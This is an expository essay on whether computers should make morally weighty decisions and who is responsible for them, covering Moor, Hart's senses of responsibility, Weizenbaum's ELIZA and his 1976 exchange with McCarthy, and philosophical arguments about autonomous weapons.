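# Should computers make morally weighty decisions, and who answers when society experiments with them?

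## What it means for a computer to decide and for someone to be responsible

Automated decision-making is the use of computers to make decisions that a person would otherwise make. These range from minor ones, such as a driver's route across a city, to grave ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, last revised 2023), judges in several American states use computed risk scores in sentencing and parole, and computer systems in some countries handle much of the decision-making on student loans, social benefits and tax returns.

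Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since at least the 1970s about whether machines should make grave decisions. Some hold that people must make them, while others hold that they should go to whoever, or whatever, makes them best. Handing a decision to a machine also raises the question of who is responsible for having tried it, because the effects often come to light only after somebody has suffered from them.

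### Decisions and the power to make them

A decision is morally weighty when it gravely affects someone's life, liberty, health or livelihood and the decider owes that person reasons for it. Examples include a judge sending a man to prison for six years, a benefits office asking a woman to return money it says it overpaid her, and a hospital withdrawing the treatment that is keeping a patient alive. Both conditions are necessary, since a flood can ruin a household as thoroughly as a wrongful debt, but nobody owes the household reasons for the flood. The prisoner, the woman and the patient's family can all ask why the decision was made, and they are owed a reply that they can check and dispute.

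Whether a computer can make such a decision depends partly on what "deciding" means. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor distinguished two senses of the word. In the narrow sense, to decide is only to select. A person who picks a card for a magician decides in this sense, and a coin can too. In the broad sense, deciding also includes finding out what the options are, weighing them, and choosing on that basis.

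People readily accept that computers make decisions in the narrow sense but deny that they do in the broad one. Moor thought they were wrong to deny it and gave A. L. Samuel's draughts (checkers) program as a counterexample. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it might reach by weighting features of the board. Over many games, some against itself, it adjusted the weights and tried new features, and it eventually beat a champion. Moor also answered the objection that real deciding must be conscious, arguing that drivers make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

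Draughts is an easy case, though, because all the weighing serves one fixed goal and it is clear who won. A judge has to consider what the man did, what he deserves, what he might do next and perhaps what will become of his children, and she has no final score to check her decision against. Much of the dispute depends on whether putting numerical weights on considerations like these amounts to weighing reasons, or only produces a selection that looks like the result of weighing them.

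Being able to make a decision is also different from having the power to make it. Moor observed that many people may be able to make the decisions that a president of the United States makes, but only one person at a time has the authority. A machine, too, can have one without the other. A program might predict reoffending better than any judge but have no influence on sentencing, while an office might let a bad program make the final decision on thousands of debts. Delegation, in this dispute, means giving a machine the power to settle a matter that a person would otherwise settle. Moor insisted on the word "decision" because he thought that anyone who gives up this power also gives up control.

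People can delegate decisions to computers to different degrees. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes closed-loop systems, which reach a decision and act on it with no human oversight, from open-loop systems, which make recommendations that a person may accept or reject. A program that sends demands for repayment by itself is closed-loop, while one that gives a judge a risk score is, at least formally, open-loop.

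It also matters how clearly people define what they are delegating. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, that people do not mind machines making decisions so long as people have decided which ones. That is simple enough for a walking robot that works out where to put its feet, but much harder for open-ended tasks. An employer who asks someone to sort out a problem does not add that they must not murder anybody or spend all the company's money on it, because they both already assume this. Greene asked how people can delegate anything to a flexible machine without delegating everything.

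### The senses of "responsible"

Suppose the benefits office's demand was wrong. A program matched the woman's file to another person's wages and sent the letter, and no official read it first. The question of who is responsible has several answers because the word "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them in the 1960s, and most writers on computers and responsibility still start from his list. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt it to machines that learn from data.

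In its weakest sense, responsibility is causal, which means being a cause of something, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element in some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The program, the analyst who wrote the matching rule and the manager who abolished the manual check all pass this test. Events such as storms can pass it too, so causal responsibility is not enough for blame.

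Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The head of the office has a duty to ensure that its demands are correct, whether or not she has ever heard of this one. Some roles carry very broad responsibility. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the examples of a captain, who is responsible for everything that happens on the ship, and a parent, who is responsible for how a child behaves. A program can have a role only in a reduced sense. Porter and colleagues accept that it has tasks, but say it has no duties.

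On their account, an outcome is morally attributable to someone who helped to cause it, did so voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. That person is blameworthy, and so deserves resentment or a demand for an apology, only if they also fell short of the care and respect that people owe one another. The manager is to blame if she abolished the check after seeing trials in which the matching failed. If every trial had gone well and the failure was a freak accident, perhaps nobody is to blame.

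Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it can exist without blame. In negligence, a claimant must show that the other party owed her a duty of care and broke it, and that the breach caused her a kind of harm the duty covers. But some liability is strict, meaning that she need not prove fault, and some is vicarious, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrong. Porter and colleagues list causation among the conditions of liability. Vicarious liability is hard to reconcile with that condition, and the classification in *What's my role?* (2024) accepts that someone can be vicariously responsible for something they did nothing to cause. So the woman might get compensation from an office in which no individual did anything blameworthy.

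She could be paid compensation and still not know why it happened. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those it affects, and to put right what went wrong. This duty depends on an ability that Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treats as the most basic kind of responsibility: the ability to give an intelligible account of oneself as a being that acts for reasons. Such an account can be a justification (there were good enough reasons for the act) or an excuse (there were good enough reasons for being in the state that led to it). Describing a mechanism is not enough. Someone whom the wind blew into a stranger can explain the collision without giving a reason for it. If Gardner is right, a printout showing how the program matched the two files is only the beginning of an answer to the woman. She can fairly ask for the office's reasons for relying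 on that match and for sending the letter without reading it.

Treating all this as one question, usually who pays, causes a practical problem. The information ethicist Helen Nissenbaum argued in the 1990s that people tend to stop looking for who is liable once they find someone to pay, and no one else is held to account. She used "accountability" to cover everyone who had a hand in the outcome. The jurist Tony Honoré took a similarly wide view in a lecture to the British Academy, arguing that people can be responsible for what they do even when they are neither morally to blame nor legally liable.

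### Moral agents and the conditions for blame

A moral agent is a being whom others can properly praise or blame for what it does. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* distinguishes moral agents by whether resentment towards them can be fitting, as it can be towards a person who throws a punch but never towards a cat that bites. Most philosophers think that present computers, like cats, are not moral agents, though for different reasons. Porter and colleagues consider it enough that a computer cannot choose not to act as it does. Other writers point to computers' lack of sentience, or of any understanding of what is at stake.

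Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders dissented in 2004, proposing that some programs should count as moral agents that are accountable without being responsible. An owner treats a dog in a similar way when correcting it for wrecking the furniture without thinking it wicked. Under their proposal, people would modify or delete programs that behaved badly, and worry less about finding the guilty human. Deborah Johnson objected that this draws attention away from the people who design and use them. Her objection looks right, at least for morally weighty decisions. Deleting the matching program would stop further letters, but it would not give the woman an explanation or her money back.

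That leaves people, and blaming a person usually requires three things. The person must have helped cause the harm and had some control over it, must have known or been able to know what might follow, and must have been free to act otherwise. Computing complicates each of these conditions.

Computing makes causal contribution harder to establish because many people contribute to a single outcome, and nobody can easily say whose part was decisive. This is known as the problem of many hands. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found it hard to blame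 any one person.

Computers make it harder to meet the knowledge condition for responsibility, because people act on outputs without being able to see how they were produced. Journalists who examined the risk scores of 7,000 American defendants in 2016 found that the scores were racially biased, which was their most disputed conclusion, and that judges did not fully understand how the scores were calculated, partly because a company owned the formula. How far that excuses a judge depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a choice between two standards for blame. The stricter one requires that a person was actually aware that the act was wrong, while the looser one requires only that they were capable of becoming aware. A judge who never asked about the formula may escape blame under the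 stricter standard, but under the looser one she may be to blame for not asking.

Automation also strains freedom by taking discretion away from the people nearest to the case. In an automated benefits system, the official on the telephone can often do little to question or change a decision, because managers and computer specialists already settled it when they turned the law into rules for the program.

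Someone may still be to blame for a machine's decision because of a choice they made months before, just as a driver too drunk to control a car is to blame for the crash because of the earlier choice to drink. But some philosophers, following Andreas Matthias, argue that machines that learn will sometimes make decisions that can't be blamed on any earlier choice. They call this a responsibility gap.

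### Two kinds of social experiment

People also say that society is "experimenting" with these machines, in one of two senses. One kind of social experiment is a deliberate test on people in ordinary life. The benefits office might randomly assign half of its cases to the program and half to officials, then compare the errors after six months. The other kind is the introduction of a technology whose effects on society nobody yet knows. The office might move every case to the program at once, with no comparison group, and learn about problems from complaints.

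A deliberate test has someone in charge who chose the question and the subjects, can stop the test, and could have asked for consent beforehand. When a technology is simply introduced, there may be no such person, and those who run it may not think of it as an experiment, though it can be just as dangerous. The engineering-ethics text *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* defines an experimental technology as one with so little operational experience that its risks and benefits are uncertain. It compares such technologies with medicine, where society insists on strict ethical controls before anyone tries a therapy on human beings. On this view, being experimental is a matter of degree, and even a new bridge is slightly experimental. Experimental technologies are also the most exposed to David Collingridge's dilemma of control, which is that a technology is easy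 to change while its effects are unknown but hard to change by the time people know them.

Blame also depends on how new the technology is. Batya Friedman wrote in 1990 about a programmer who released a self-copying program, a "worm", onto the internet as an experiment and lost control of it when it spread far faster than he expected. Nobody would accept ignorance as an excuse now, when everyone in computing knows what worms do, but at the time it was less clear that he had been negligent. Those who first use a new kind of system have the best claim to ignorance, so the first people it harms are the least likely to find anyone to blame. They may still have a claim on someone who is liable, or who must answer for the harm.

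There are four positions on these questions. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, held that people should make some decisions themselves, however well a machine might make them. Moor held that whether a computer should make a decision depends on its competence, judged case by case on evidence, except that computers should never decide our basic goals and values. Others, including Arthur Kuflik, hold that people may hand over many decisions, but someone must always oversee the machine and answer for what it does. A fourth position, from engineering ethics, is that every introduction of a new technology is an experiment on the public and must meet certain conditions before it may go ahead.

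## Weizenbaum's case for keeping judgement with people

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) fled Nazi Germany with his parents at thirteen and became a computer scientist in the United States. In the 1950s he helped automate the Bank of America's handling of cheques, and in 1963 he joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people ought not to give some tasks to computers. Two of his examples were the work of a judge and the work of a psychiatrist, though he did not claim that computers would be unable to do either.

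### What he saw in people's reactions to ELIZA

Weizenbaum's argument grew out of ELIZA, a program he wrote that held typed conversations in English and that he described in print in 1966. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of ELIZA written after the release of ChatGPT, explains that the program scanned each sentence from left to right, looked up every word in a dictionary of keywords, and transformed the sentence using a rule attached to a keyword. Some keywords outranked others. "Everybody", for example, outranked "I" because people who say "everybody" often have a particular person in mind, and the program could ask who that was.

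DOCTOR, ELIZA's best-known set of rules, parodied a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world, and his program contained almost no information about it. If someone typed that they were unhappy, ELIZA returned a question about why they were unhappy.

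People became attached to ELIZA very quickly. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* retells a story that Weizenbaum repeated for the rest of his life. His secretary, who had seen him create the program, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room to give her some privacy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* he wrote that even very short exposure could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He had been publishing explanations of how such illusions worked since 1962, but he thought that most people do not understand computers at all, and so can explain what a computer does only by comparing it with their own thinking. Some of his colleagues looked forward to cheap automated therapy for everyone.

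These anecdotes suggest that people readily credit a machine with understanding it does not have. A patient's feeling that DOCTOR understood her is therefore poor evidence that it did, and a court official might make the same mistake about a program that recommends sentences. But because they are only anecdotes, about a program that made no weighty decisions, they cannot show that a computer would make a bad judge.

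### From a human life to alien grounds

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become. But he denied that a computer could come to know people as people know one another. Humans get that knowledge by growing up among other humans, whereas a computer must experience the world differently. Its intelligence would therefore always be "alien" to human intelligence over "a certain range of human affairs".

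The Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) disliked much of the book, but in *Weizenbaum book* he called this its "persuasive kernel". As he restated it, compassion and judgement require the lifelong experience of being human and sharing love. Weizenbaum made the same point at a panel in Davos two months before his death, saying of an artificial companion that "she was never a child".

Weizenbaum's argument does not count against a computer that plays draughts or sorts cheques, because nobody needs a childhood to do those things. But a judge deciding whether to send a man to prison for six years knows from her own life what it is to feel ashamed or to miss someone. A computer might combine figures on reoffending and on what happens to prisoners' families and reach the same sentence as she would. On Weizenbaum's view, it would still have done so without understanding what the sentence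 meant to the man.

Weizenbaum compared judicial and psychiatric decisions by computer to a very sophisticated way of flipping coins. Some of the decisions might be correct, he wrote, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He therefore concluded that computers "ought not" to be given such tasks, rather than that they cannot do them. A claim that computers cannot do a job is refuted as soon as somebody builds one that can. He also thought it wrong to conclude that computers could never do something because of what people do not yet know.

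His "ought not" still depends on his belief that computers could not live a human life. He put the conclusion less firmly in another sentence, which The New Republic quotes, writing that people have no way "now" of making computers wise, and so ought not "now" to give them tasks that demand wisdom. That ban would end if a computer became wise, whereas the ban on computer judges sounds permanent. The two are consistent if wisdom requires a human life, but a sceptic would want him to prove that it does.

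Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. On page 259 of the book, in a passage that *The Limits of Computation* reproduces, he wrote that instrumental reason (reasoning about the means to a given end) can make decisions, "but there is all the difference between deciding and choosing". Summaries of the book often mention this contrast. According to *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary from the American Social Science Research Council, deciding is a computation that someone could program, while choice comes from judgement.

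That passage is about power, however, and does not contain the neat definitions. Science promised people power, he argued, but left them in servitude and impotence, because power is nothing without the power to choose. He therefore also worried about the people who delegate, since a society might go on receiving decisions from its machines after it had stopped choosing what it wanted.

### The applications he would give up

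Weizenbaum named two kinds of computer application that people should rule out or approach only with great care. Bruce Buchanan, who taught computer science at Stanford, quoted both in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). One kind, which includes machine psychotherapy, puts a computer in place of "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". Weizenbaum classed it with projects that amount to an attack on life itself.

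The other kind has "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". Weizenbaum's remarks on automatic speech recognition show what he feared. The US Defense Department was paying for the research and, he said, saw it as a long step towards an automated battlefield. He expected governments and other large organisations to use the results for eavesdropping. He cited a 1975 *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort through nearly all the cable and telex messages leaving the country. He thought only technical limits kept the agency from doing the same with telephone calls.

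This is already a worry about experiments on society, that is, introducing a technology whose effects nobody yet knows. If its side effects are unforeseeable and irreversible, the people who introduce it cannot tell beforehand what it will do, and nobody can call off the experiment when the results come in. Weizenbaum also saw how a technology becomes hard to withdraw. Organisations had brought in computers to "help" with analyses and decisions, and the systems had then outgrown their users' understanding and become indispensable. *The Limits of Computation* adds that people may become afraid to modify such a system because they do not know what would follow. Collingridge's control dilemma describes much the same problem.

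Lederberg also called a complex program an experiment "to be validated only by experience", but he did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which innovations were dangerous. He conceded that speech recognition might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but argued that it might also free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words.

Buchanan objected that almost any research worth applying in the next century, in energy or transport for example, would have side effects that nobody could foresee. This would be decisive against an objection to unforeseeable effects alone, but Weizenbaum objected to effects that were also irreversible, which Buchanan overlooked. A benefits office may be able to end a trial and repay everyone it harmed, but going back is much harder once it has dismissed its staff and destroyed the paper files. Still, people seldom know in advance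 which effects they will be able to reverse.

Buchanan had a more damaging complaint about how Weizenbaum defended these limits. Weizenbaum asked scientists to follow an "inner voice", and he wondered why anyone should have to explain the obligation not to treat life as an object. Buchanan answered that scientists owe the public reasons for stopping research as much as for continuing it, and that nobody is safer merely because a scientist has consulted his conscience. The complaint is fair, because Weizenbaum himself would not accept even a correct verdict if it rested on the wrong grounds.

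### The exchange of 1976

The harshest critic was John McCarthy, a leading artificial intelligence researcher at Stanford. In an early draft of his review, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them. He said the book's attack on mechanistic thinking would rule out medicine if taken literally, though he doubted that Weizenbaum meant it that way. A fuller draft listed what McCarthy took to be the book's main points, beginning with the claim that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans.

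Weizenbaum replied in April that McCarthy had misread him. He said the book's main point, if it had one, was that no single way of seeing the world is enough to understand it, whether science, religion or the comparison of people with computers. He said he had never set a limit on the reasoning power of computers, and could quote the page on which he declined to. He did accept one item on McCarthy's list as it stood, that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do.

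Weizenbaum was right about the misreading, but correcting it did not answer McCarthy's better objection. McCarthy asked what could be wrong with using a psychotherapy program if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but harms the patient. Surgeons who spend years treating patients as things to cut and sew may come to see everyone that way, including themselves. Weizenbaum feared that a machine's patients would likewise come to see themselves as objects.

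McCarthy (1976) followed two days later with *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. He preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. On this view, doctors already count a treatment's harm when they judge whether it works. He thought work on a computer psychotherapist was premature and knew of no program he would support, but he suggested judging any future one with the precautions that medicine takes over efficacy and side effects.

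McCarthy also attacked the premise that understanding people requires a life like theirs. He pointed out that people who are deaf, mute and blind develop views of the world surprisingly similar to other people's. The example proves less than he wanted, because these people still have human bodies and a human upbringing. But it does show that a person can miss a great deal of ordinary experience and still understand others, so Weizenbaum needed to say which experiences a judge must have.

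Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, was more sympathetic. In Kuipers (1976), *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, he agreed that an enormous cultural gulf would separate an intelligent computer from human beings. He thought social scientists could say a good deal about how much culture a judge or a psychiatrist must share with the people they deal with. He concluded that a computer would be unsuitable for either job, but called this a technical judgement rather than a moral one. He also said that until somebody knew what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, a human must be responsible for anything a machine did.

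Buchanan reduced the book to a short argument. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and computers can never fully understand human problems, so it is wrong to give computers tasks that require such understanding. He doubted that the first premise was easy to apply, since an election rightly treats voters as anonymous. He also thought that a program became less dangerous if it could show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, and if the manager using it was able and willing to overrule it. Weizenbaum told Buchanan that September that the review was too deep to answer without considerable thought, and that he would not find the time.

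### Whether "alien grounds" is a moral reason

If a computer judge's sentences proved, over ten years, at least as good as those of human judges on every measure anyone proposed, Kuipers would have to withdraw his objection, because he predicted that the cultural gulf would lead to bad work. Weizenbaum would not have to withdraw his, because he had already allowed that the decisions might be correct. Any reason he has against this judge must be a moral one. Moor, who thinks competence should settle the matter, disagrees with Weizenbaum here.

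Neither the comparison with coins nor the fear about patients' self-image gives the reason for keeping judgement with people. A coin is a bad judge because it ignores the case, even when it happens to land on the right answer, but a computer that sentences well year after year must be responding to something in the cases. The fear about self-image is a prediction, and McCarthy was right that people could test it. ELIZA gives that prediction little support, because its users treated a machine as a person, which is different from treating themselves as machines.

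Weizenbaum gave a better reason in a 1972 article. He argued that when no human is responsible any longer for "what the machine says", no question of justice arises and there is no basis on which to challenge it. The man facing six years in prison is entitled to reasons he can check and dispute. If nobody can give him any, the court has failed him, even if six years is the right sentence. This moral reason doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes, and none of the critics refuted it.

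This argument supports less than Weizenbaum wanted, though. It counts against decisions made on grounds that nobody can state and defend, but people might be able to state and defend a machine's grounds even if those grounds are alien. A program of the kind Buchanan described might produce quite a good account of its grounds, while a human judge who hides a prejudice behind a formula would fail the same test. Lederberg similarly said that human leaders, too, must earn people's trust by their experience of being human. Weizenbaum's argument also gives no way to weigh accuracy against the explanation owed to each prisoner, even if the computer would imprison far fewer innocent people.

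The psychiatrist's case is somewhat different, because being understood may be part of therapy itself, whereas a prison sentence is separate from the judge's understanding of it. If so, a program that only seems to understand gives the patient something other than therapy, even if she feels better. This is a strong reason to tell her what she is talking to, but a weaker reason to forbid her to use it, unless Weizenbaum's prediction about the damage to people's view of themselves comes true. Later philosophers have tried to find firmer support for a ban by arguing that machines cannot act for moral reasons at all.

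Recent writers have mostly taken his side. The New Republic begins with a head of safety at OpenAI who felt "heard & warm" after talking to ChatGPT about stress, and it presents Weizenbaum as a neglected prophet. He is less neglected in German, where the book had reached its fifteenth edition by 2020, according to Sarasin (2022). *The Limits of Computation* argues that his warnings about dependence and about decisions that nobody can contest are more pressing now than when he wrote. *Judging Computation* connects the passage on judges with a fear of using computers where people do not understand the decision problem. That reading brings him closer to Kuipers, since people might one day understand the problem.

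The OpenAI story supports his prediction that people would attribute understanding to machines, but it has little bearing on whether a correct verdict can rest on unacceptable grounds. The newer programs also complicate his premise about upbringing. *The Limits of Computation* notes that ChatGPT's underlying model learned from real conversations and articles written by people, so although it had no childhood, it learned from many people who did. Weizenbaum's argument does not settle whether this would make its grounds for a decision less alien or only make them sound more human.

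## Arguments from moral reasons and dignity

Weizenbaum believed that a computer's verdict could be correct and still rest on grounds nobody should accept. Later philosophers have tried to explain what would be wrong with such a verdict. Many of them write about weapons because killing is the gravest decision anyone could delegate.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person activates the weapon, which then attacks based on sensor data and a preset description of its targets. That person may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. A drone whose pilot picks each target is not autonomous in this sense.

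Many objections to autonomous weapons are predictions, for example that they will hit the wrong people or make political leaders more careless about going to war. Better engineering or policy might remove these worries. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins look for objections that would still apply if the weapons won a just war with the fewest possible casualties among civilians and soldiers on both sides. Such an objection has to identify a wrong done to somebody rather than a worse outcome. For example, a judge who convicts a guilty man without letting him speak wrongs him even though the verdict is correct.

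### Moral judgement without rules

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two arguments in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They worked within just war theory, which concerns when and how people may fight, and which on their reading requires fighters who can recognise moral reasons and act on them. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), set out their first argument in three steps:

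1. A weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that people could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, no autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has good support. Following Aristotle, John McDowell argued in 1979 that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part, so that however subtle the rules, applying them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Suppose an army programs its weapons not to fire on anyone who surrenders, and defines surrender as raising both hands. A man with a broken arm surrenders by raising one. The army can add a clause for him, but it will need another for the man who raises both hands to throw a grenade.

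The first premise is much weaker, because it assumes that programmers must spell out everything a machine does. Danaher pointed out that in machine learning the programmer supplies only a procedure for finding patterns in a large set of examples, and the machine derives its own principles from them. Even Samuel's draughts program adjusted its own weights. If McDowell is right, good judges cannot state everything they know, but a trained system can learn from their judgements instead.

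Purves and colleagues could answer that finding patterns is not the same as judging. They mentioned several things that judgement might require, including consciousness and practical wisdom, and doubted that a computer could have any of them. But an argument that machines lack consciousness needs its own defence, because it is separate from the argument about rules.

Even if the argument from rules were sound, it would not show that machines kill more people wrongly. Purves and colleagues distinguished three kinds of mistake. A soldier makes an empirical mistake if he takes a camera for a gun, a practical one if he fires a moment too late, and a moral one if he knows all the facts but weighs them badly. They accepted that machines might make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Danaher imagined a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a weapon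 with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. He invented the figures, but anyone who prefers the soldier in this case needs a reason other than the number of wrongful deaths.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser offer such a reason in their second argument. Its first premise is that whoever decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons. A soldier should shoot a man because he is an enemy combatant, not out of hatred. The second premise is that acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness, and that machines have none of these. They conclude that there is something wrong with letting a machine decide whom to kill, even if it picks exactly the targets a conscientious soldier would.

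The first premise has a long history. Augustine and Aquinas both cared about a soldier's state of mind as well as his conduct. Purves and colleagues also appealed to the unease people feel about a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by moral reasons. Armies cannot always screen such people out, but it would be much worse for a state to adopt a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight.

An obvious reply is that people often act for bad reasons. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped make the original argument, concede that it "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, concern about motives would be a reason to replace them with machines. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, also starts from the fact that soldiers do not always act ideally,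 and argues that autonomous weapons can be morally preferable.

Nobody knows how often soldiers kill from bad motives, but there is some evidence about how they behave. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* cites a 2006 study by the US Army Surgeon General's office from the Iraq War, and calls the numbers of war crimes that troops admitted, or saw and did not report, "staggering". The roboticist Ronald Arkin relied mainly on this study when he proposed that a robot need only behave better than the average soldier. The study records conduct, so it supports arguments about outcomes better than arguments about motives. Still, it makes it harder to justify comparing machines with an ideal soldier who always acts for the right reasons.

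A different reply is that an artillery shell has no reasons either, and few people object to it on that ground. The usual answer is that the gunner chooses the target and has reasons for choosing it. That answer is harder to apply to landmines, because a mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps long after the soldier who laid it has gone home, and nobody chose that victim.

Purves and colleagues considered an improved mine that could tell soldiers from civilians. They accepted that it would face a serious objection that ordinary mines do not, because only the improved mine would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons. But they granted that sparing civilians would make it a moral improvement. Most people would surely rather have the improved mine near their village, so the objection cannot be very strong in this case. Purves and colleagues held that the lack of right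 reasons always counts against an autonomous weapon, but that a large enough improvement on human conduct could outweigh it.

### The authority to judge

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021), a philosopher at Monash University, makes a broader argument that applies to hospitals and courts as well as war. He draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita and begins with a story. Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years in worse health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam cannot decide, so he installs an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. He does what it suggests and sleeps easily that night.

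Sparrow expects readers to find Adam's behaviour shallow. Nobody thinks the same of Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, or of Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about his engine. It doesn't matter who does Brian's sum, as long as the answer is right. But Adam's dilemma is his to resolve, and any remorse he feels later will be about his own decision, whoever advised him.

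Sparrow also thinks that moral advice gets its weight partly from the life of the person who gives it. The same sentiment can be profound from a wise person and banal on a tea towel. He argues that a moral decision has to be somebody's own, made by someone capable of remorse, and that moral advice has authority only if the adviser's life and character give it weight. In his view, machines cannot feel remorse and have no such lives, so they can neither make moral decisions nor advise on them with authority. This resembles Weizenbaum's claim that understanding people requires a human upbringing, but Sparrow is also concerned with whether machines have the standing to decide or advise.

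The story is less convincing as evidence about machines than it first seems, because Adam's mistake is to stop thinking, and he could do that with a human adviser too. He would be no wiser if he had telephoned a much-loved aunt and done whatever she said without thinking. Sparrow agrees that Adam would remain responsible whoever advised him, and that a machine can help in the way a book can. If Adam had used the app to consider his choice from another angle and then made up his own mind, it is hard to see what he would have done wrong.

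Adam's choice is also unlike most decisions officials make. It concerns a father he loves, and another son might reasonably think about it differently. But a man facing six years in prison would have reason to complain if the length of his sentence depended on which judge he got. The law is meant to make judges interchangeable, and to that extent sentencing is more like Charles's engine than Adam's dilemma. Sparrow's view has more force where the law leaves room for mercy, because someone who pleads for mercy is asking another person to be moved by his life.

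Sparrow concludes that if machines cannot be moral, people must be doing all the ethics. He holds the designers or the users responsible for whatever the machine does, even in situations they could not anticipate, and argues that this responsibility may be a strong reason not to use the machine when enough is at stake. In 2007 he had argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon did.

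### Dignity and the permission to kill

An argument from dignity concerns what the victim is owed, whereas the arguments about reasons and standing concern what the decider lacks. Peter Asaro developed an argument from dignity in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), and Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, took similar concerns to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. In its simplest form, the argument is that anyone who takes a person's life or liberty must be able to understand what they are taking. On this view, letting a machine kill or condemn a person violates that person's dignity because a machine cannot understand what a life is.

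Asaro connected this with due process, the right to fair treatment under the law. Skerker and colleagues report that, in his view, due process includes the right to question the rules, to question whether they fit the case, and to appeal to human understanding. The argument fits the case of the woman with the wrongful benefits debt, who lacked these rights. It fits battlefields less well, because a soldier under artillery fire cannot appeal to anyone either.

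A defendant might also prefer the more accurate judge. Suppose that human judges convict four in every hundred innocent defendants, and that a machine would convict one. An innocent woman who asked for the machine would not be showing a lack of self-respect, and if the court refused her in the name of dignity, it would be unclear whose dignity it was protecting. But her choice should not bind a defendant who wants a human judge despite the higher risk of error. The argument therefore seems to support a right to a human decision, which each person may give up, better than a general ban on machine judges. People attacked in war are not offered this choice.

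In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow tried to explain what is disrespectful about a machine that kills soldiers. He conceded that the usual criticisms do not prove such weapons inherently unable to distinguish legitimate targets from others, or rule out every constrained use of them. Drawing on Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972), he argued that fighting justly requires a relationship between persons, in which the attacker acknowledges what makes the target a legitimate one. He thought that when a robot selects the target, nobody really decides whether that person should live or die, and that this treats the enemy "like vermin".

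Skerker and colleagues think he misread Nagel, who was concerned that people should be attacked for what they have chosen to do, such as becoming a combatant, and not for their ethnicity or for being in the wrong place. A weapon that discriminated well could meet that requirement better than many soldiers. They nevertheless think that Sparrow was right about the disrespect, and offer another account of it:

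1. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers because each side has given up, to the other side's soldiers, its right not to be a target.
2. People can give up this right only to someone who can bear duties, and this requires an understanding of the value of human life.
3. A machine cannot have that understanding, because it has no life of its own to value and cannot fear death.
4. Therefore, soldiers have not given up the right to machines, and an officer who sends a machine to kill them wrongs them.

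The officer has permission to kill, but he cannot pass it on. Similarly, a client who lets an accountant see her tax records has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive cannot have his seven-year-old daughter negotiate for him.

This argument deals with the earlier replies better than the argument from right reasons does. It requires that soldiers be able to act for moral reasons, even if they sometimes don't, so bad motives are no longer a problem for it. It also distinguishes autonomous weapons from shells. An officer who fires a missile from a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he chooses to target them and can feel the weight of that choice.

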